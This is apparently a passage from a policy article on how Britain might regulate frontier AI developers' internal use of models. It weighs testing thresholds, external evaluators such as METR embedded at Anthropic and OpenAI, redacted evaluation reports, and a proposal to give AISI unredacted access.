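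The committee wants controls on internal use, training and containment. A law could require a test before a company runs a new model as an agent on its own systems or uses it to train another model. Deciding when to test would be difficult. Public release is easy to identify, but a company may create many versions during training and give some to a few engineers within hours. Testing every version would be impossible, and a rule that covered only "major" versions would lead to arguments over which ones counted.

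A threshold based on how widely a company uses a model internally would be easier to apply. For instance, the duty might begin when the model can change important software without a person approving each change. Officials would rely on the company's records to know when this happened, so they would need a right to inspect them, and staff who reported a breach would need legal protection.

Britain could apply such a rule directly at Google DeepMind's London offices, but most other leading models are built abroad. Parliament could make companies disclose how they used a model internally before selling it in Britain, but this information would arrive after much of the danger had passed. American law could reach these laboratories much more effectively, but the White House's June order created only a voluntary review, limited to hacking ability.

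### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing outside evaluators inside a company could help them assess models used internally, because they would not have to wait for a launch. Lin reports that since October 2026 Anthropic has let six METR researchers see about as much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them leave out certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture.

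Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners who work on a bank's premises. The comparison overstates their independence, because a bank examiner has a legal right to be there and the bank cannot choose a different one. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end its access. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four groups makes it less likely that one team's blind spot will go unnoticed, although each may see only part of the company's work. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can compare their practices, but a mistake in its methods could affect what the public knows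 about both.

These evaluators can learn things that AISI would struggle to find out in a few weeks before a launch. They can watch how staff use an unfinished model, and read records of tests that never appear in a system card. If a company changes its plans, they can ask why at the time. But after months of working beside a company's staff, an evaluator may come to accept the company's assumptions, or avoid a criticism that could end a useful relationship.

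Redactions were the first public test of these arrangements. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence and asked whether companies would really accept Burnham's principles. On 4 December, his committee was still asking for the full METR report.

Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is plausible, since details of how it uses AI in research could save a rival months of work. But the company decides which passages to remove, and readers can't tell whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. METR could publish a short statement on whether the missing passages affect its conclusions. That would help if readers trust METR, but officials deciding about safety may need to see the evidence themselves.

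Giving government a confidential, unredacted copy would protect most trade secrets and let officials check the redactions. Illinois will let its yearly auditors read unredacted documents, and Parliament could give AISI the same right when a company sells a model in Britain. This would demand less of companies than handing over the model before every launch, and it would let people outside the company see evidence about internal use. A developer could still refuse by leaving the British market, and officials would learn from the documents only about the dangers that the evaluators had thought to record.
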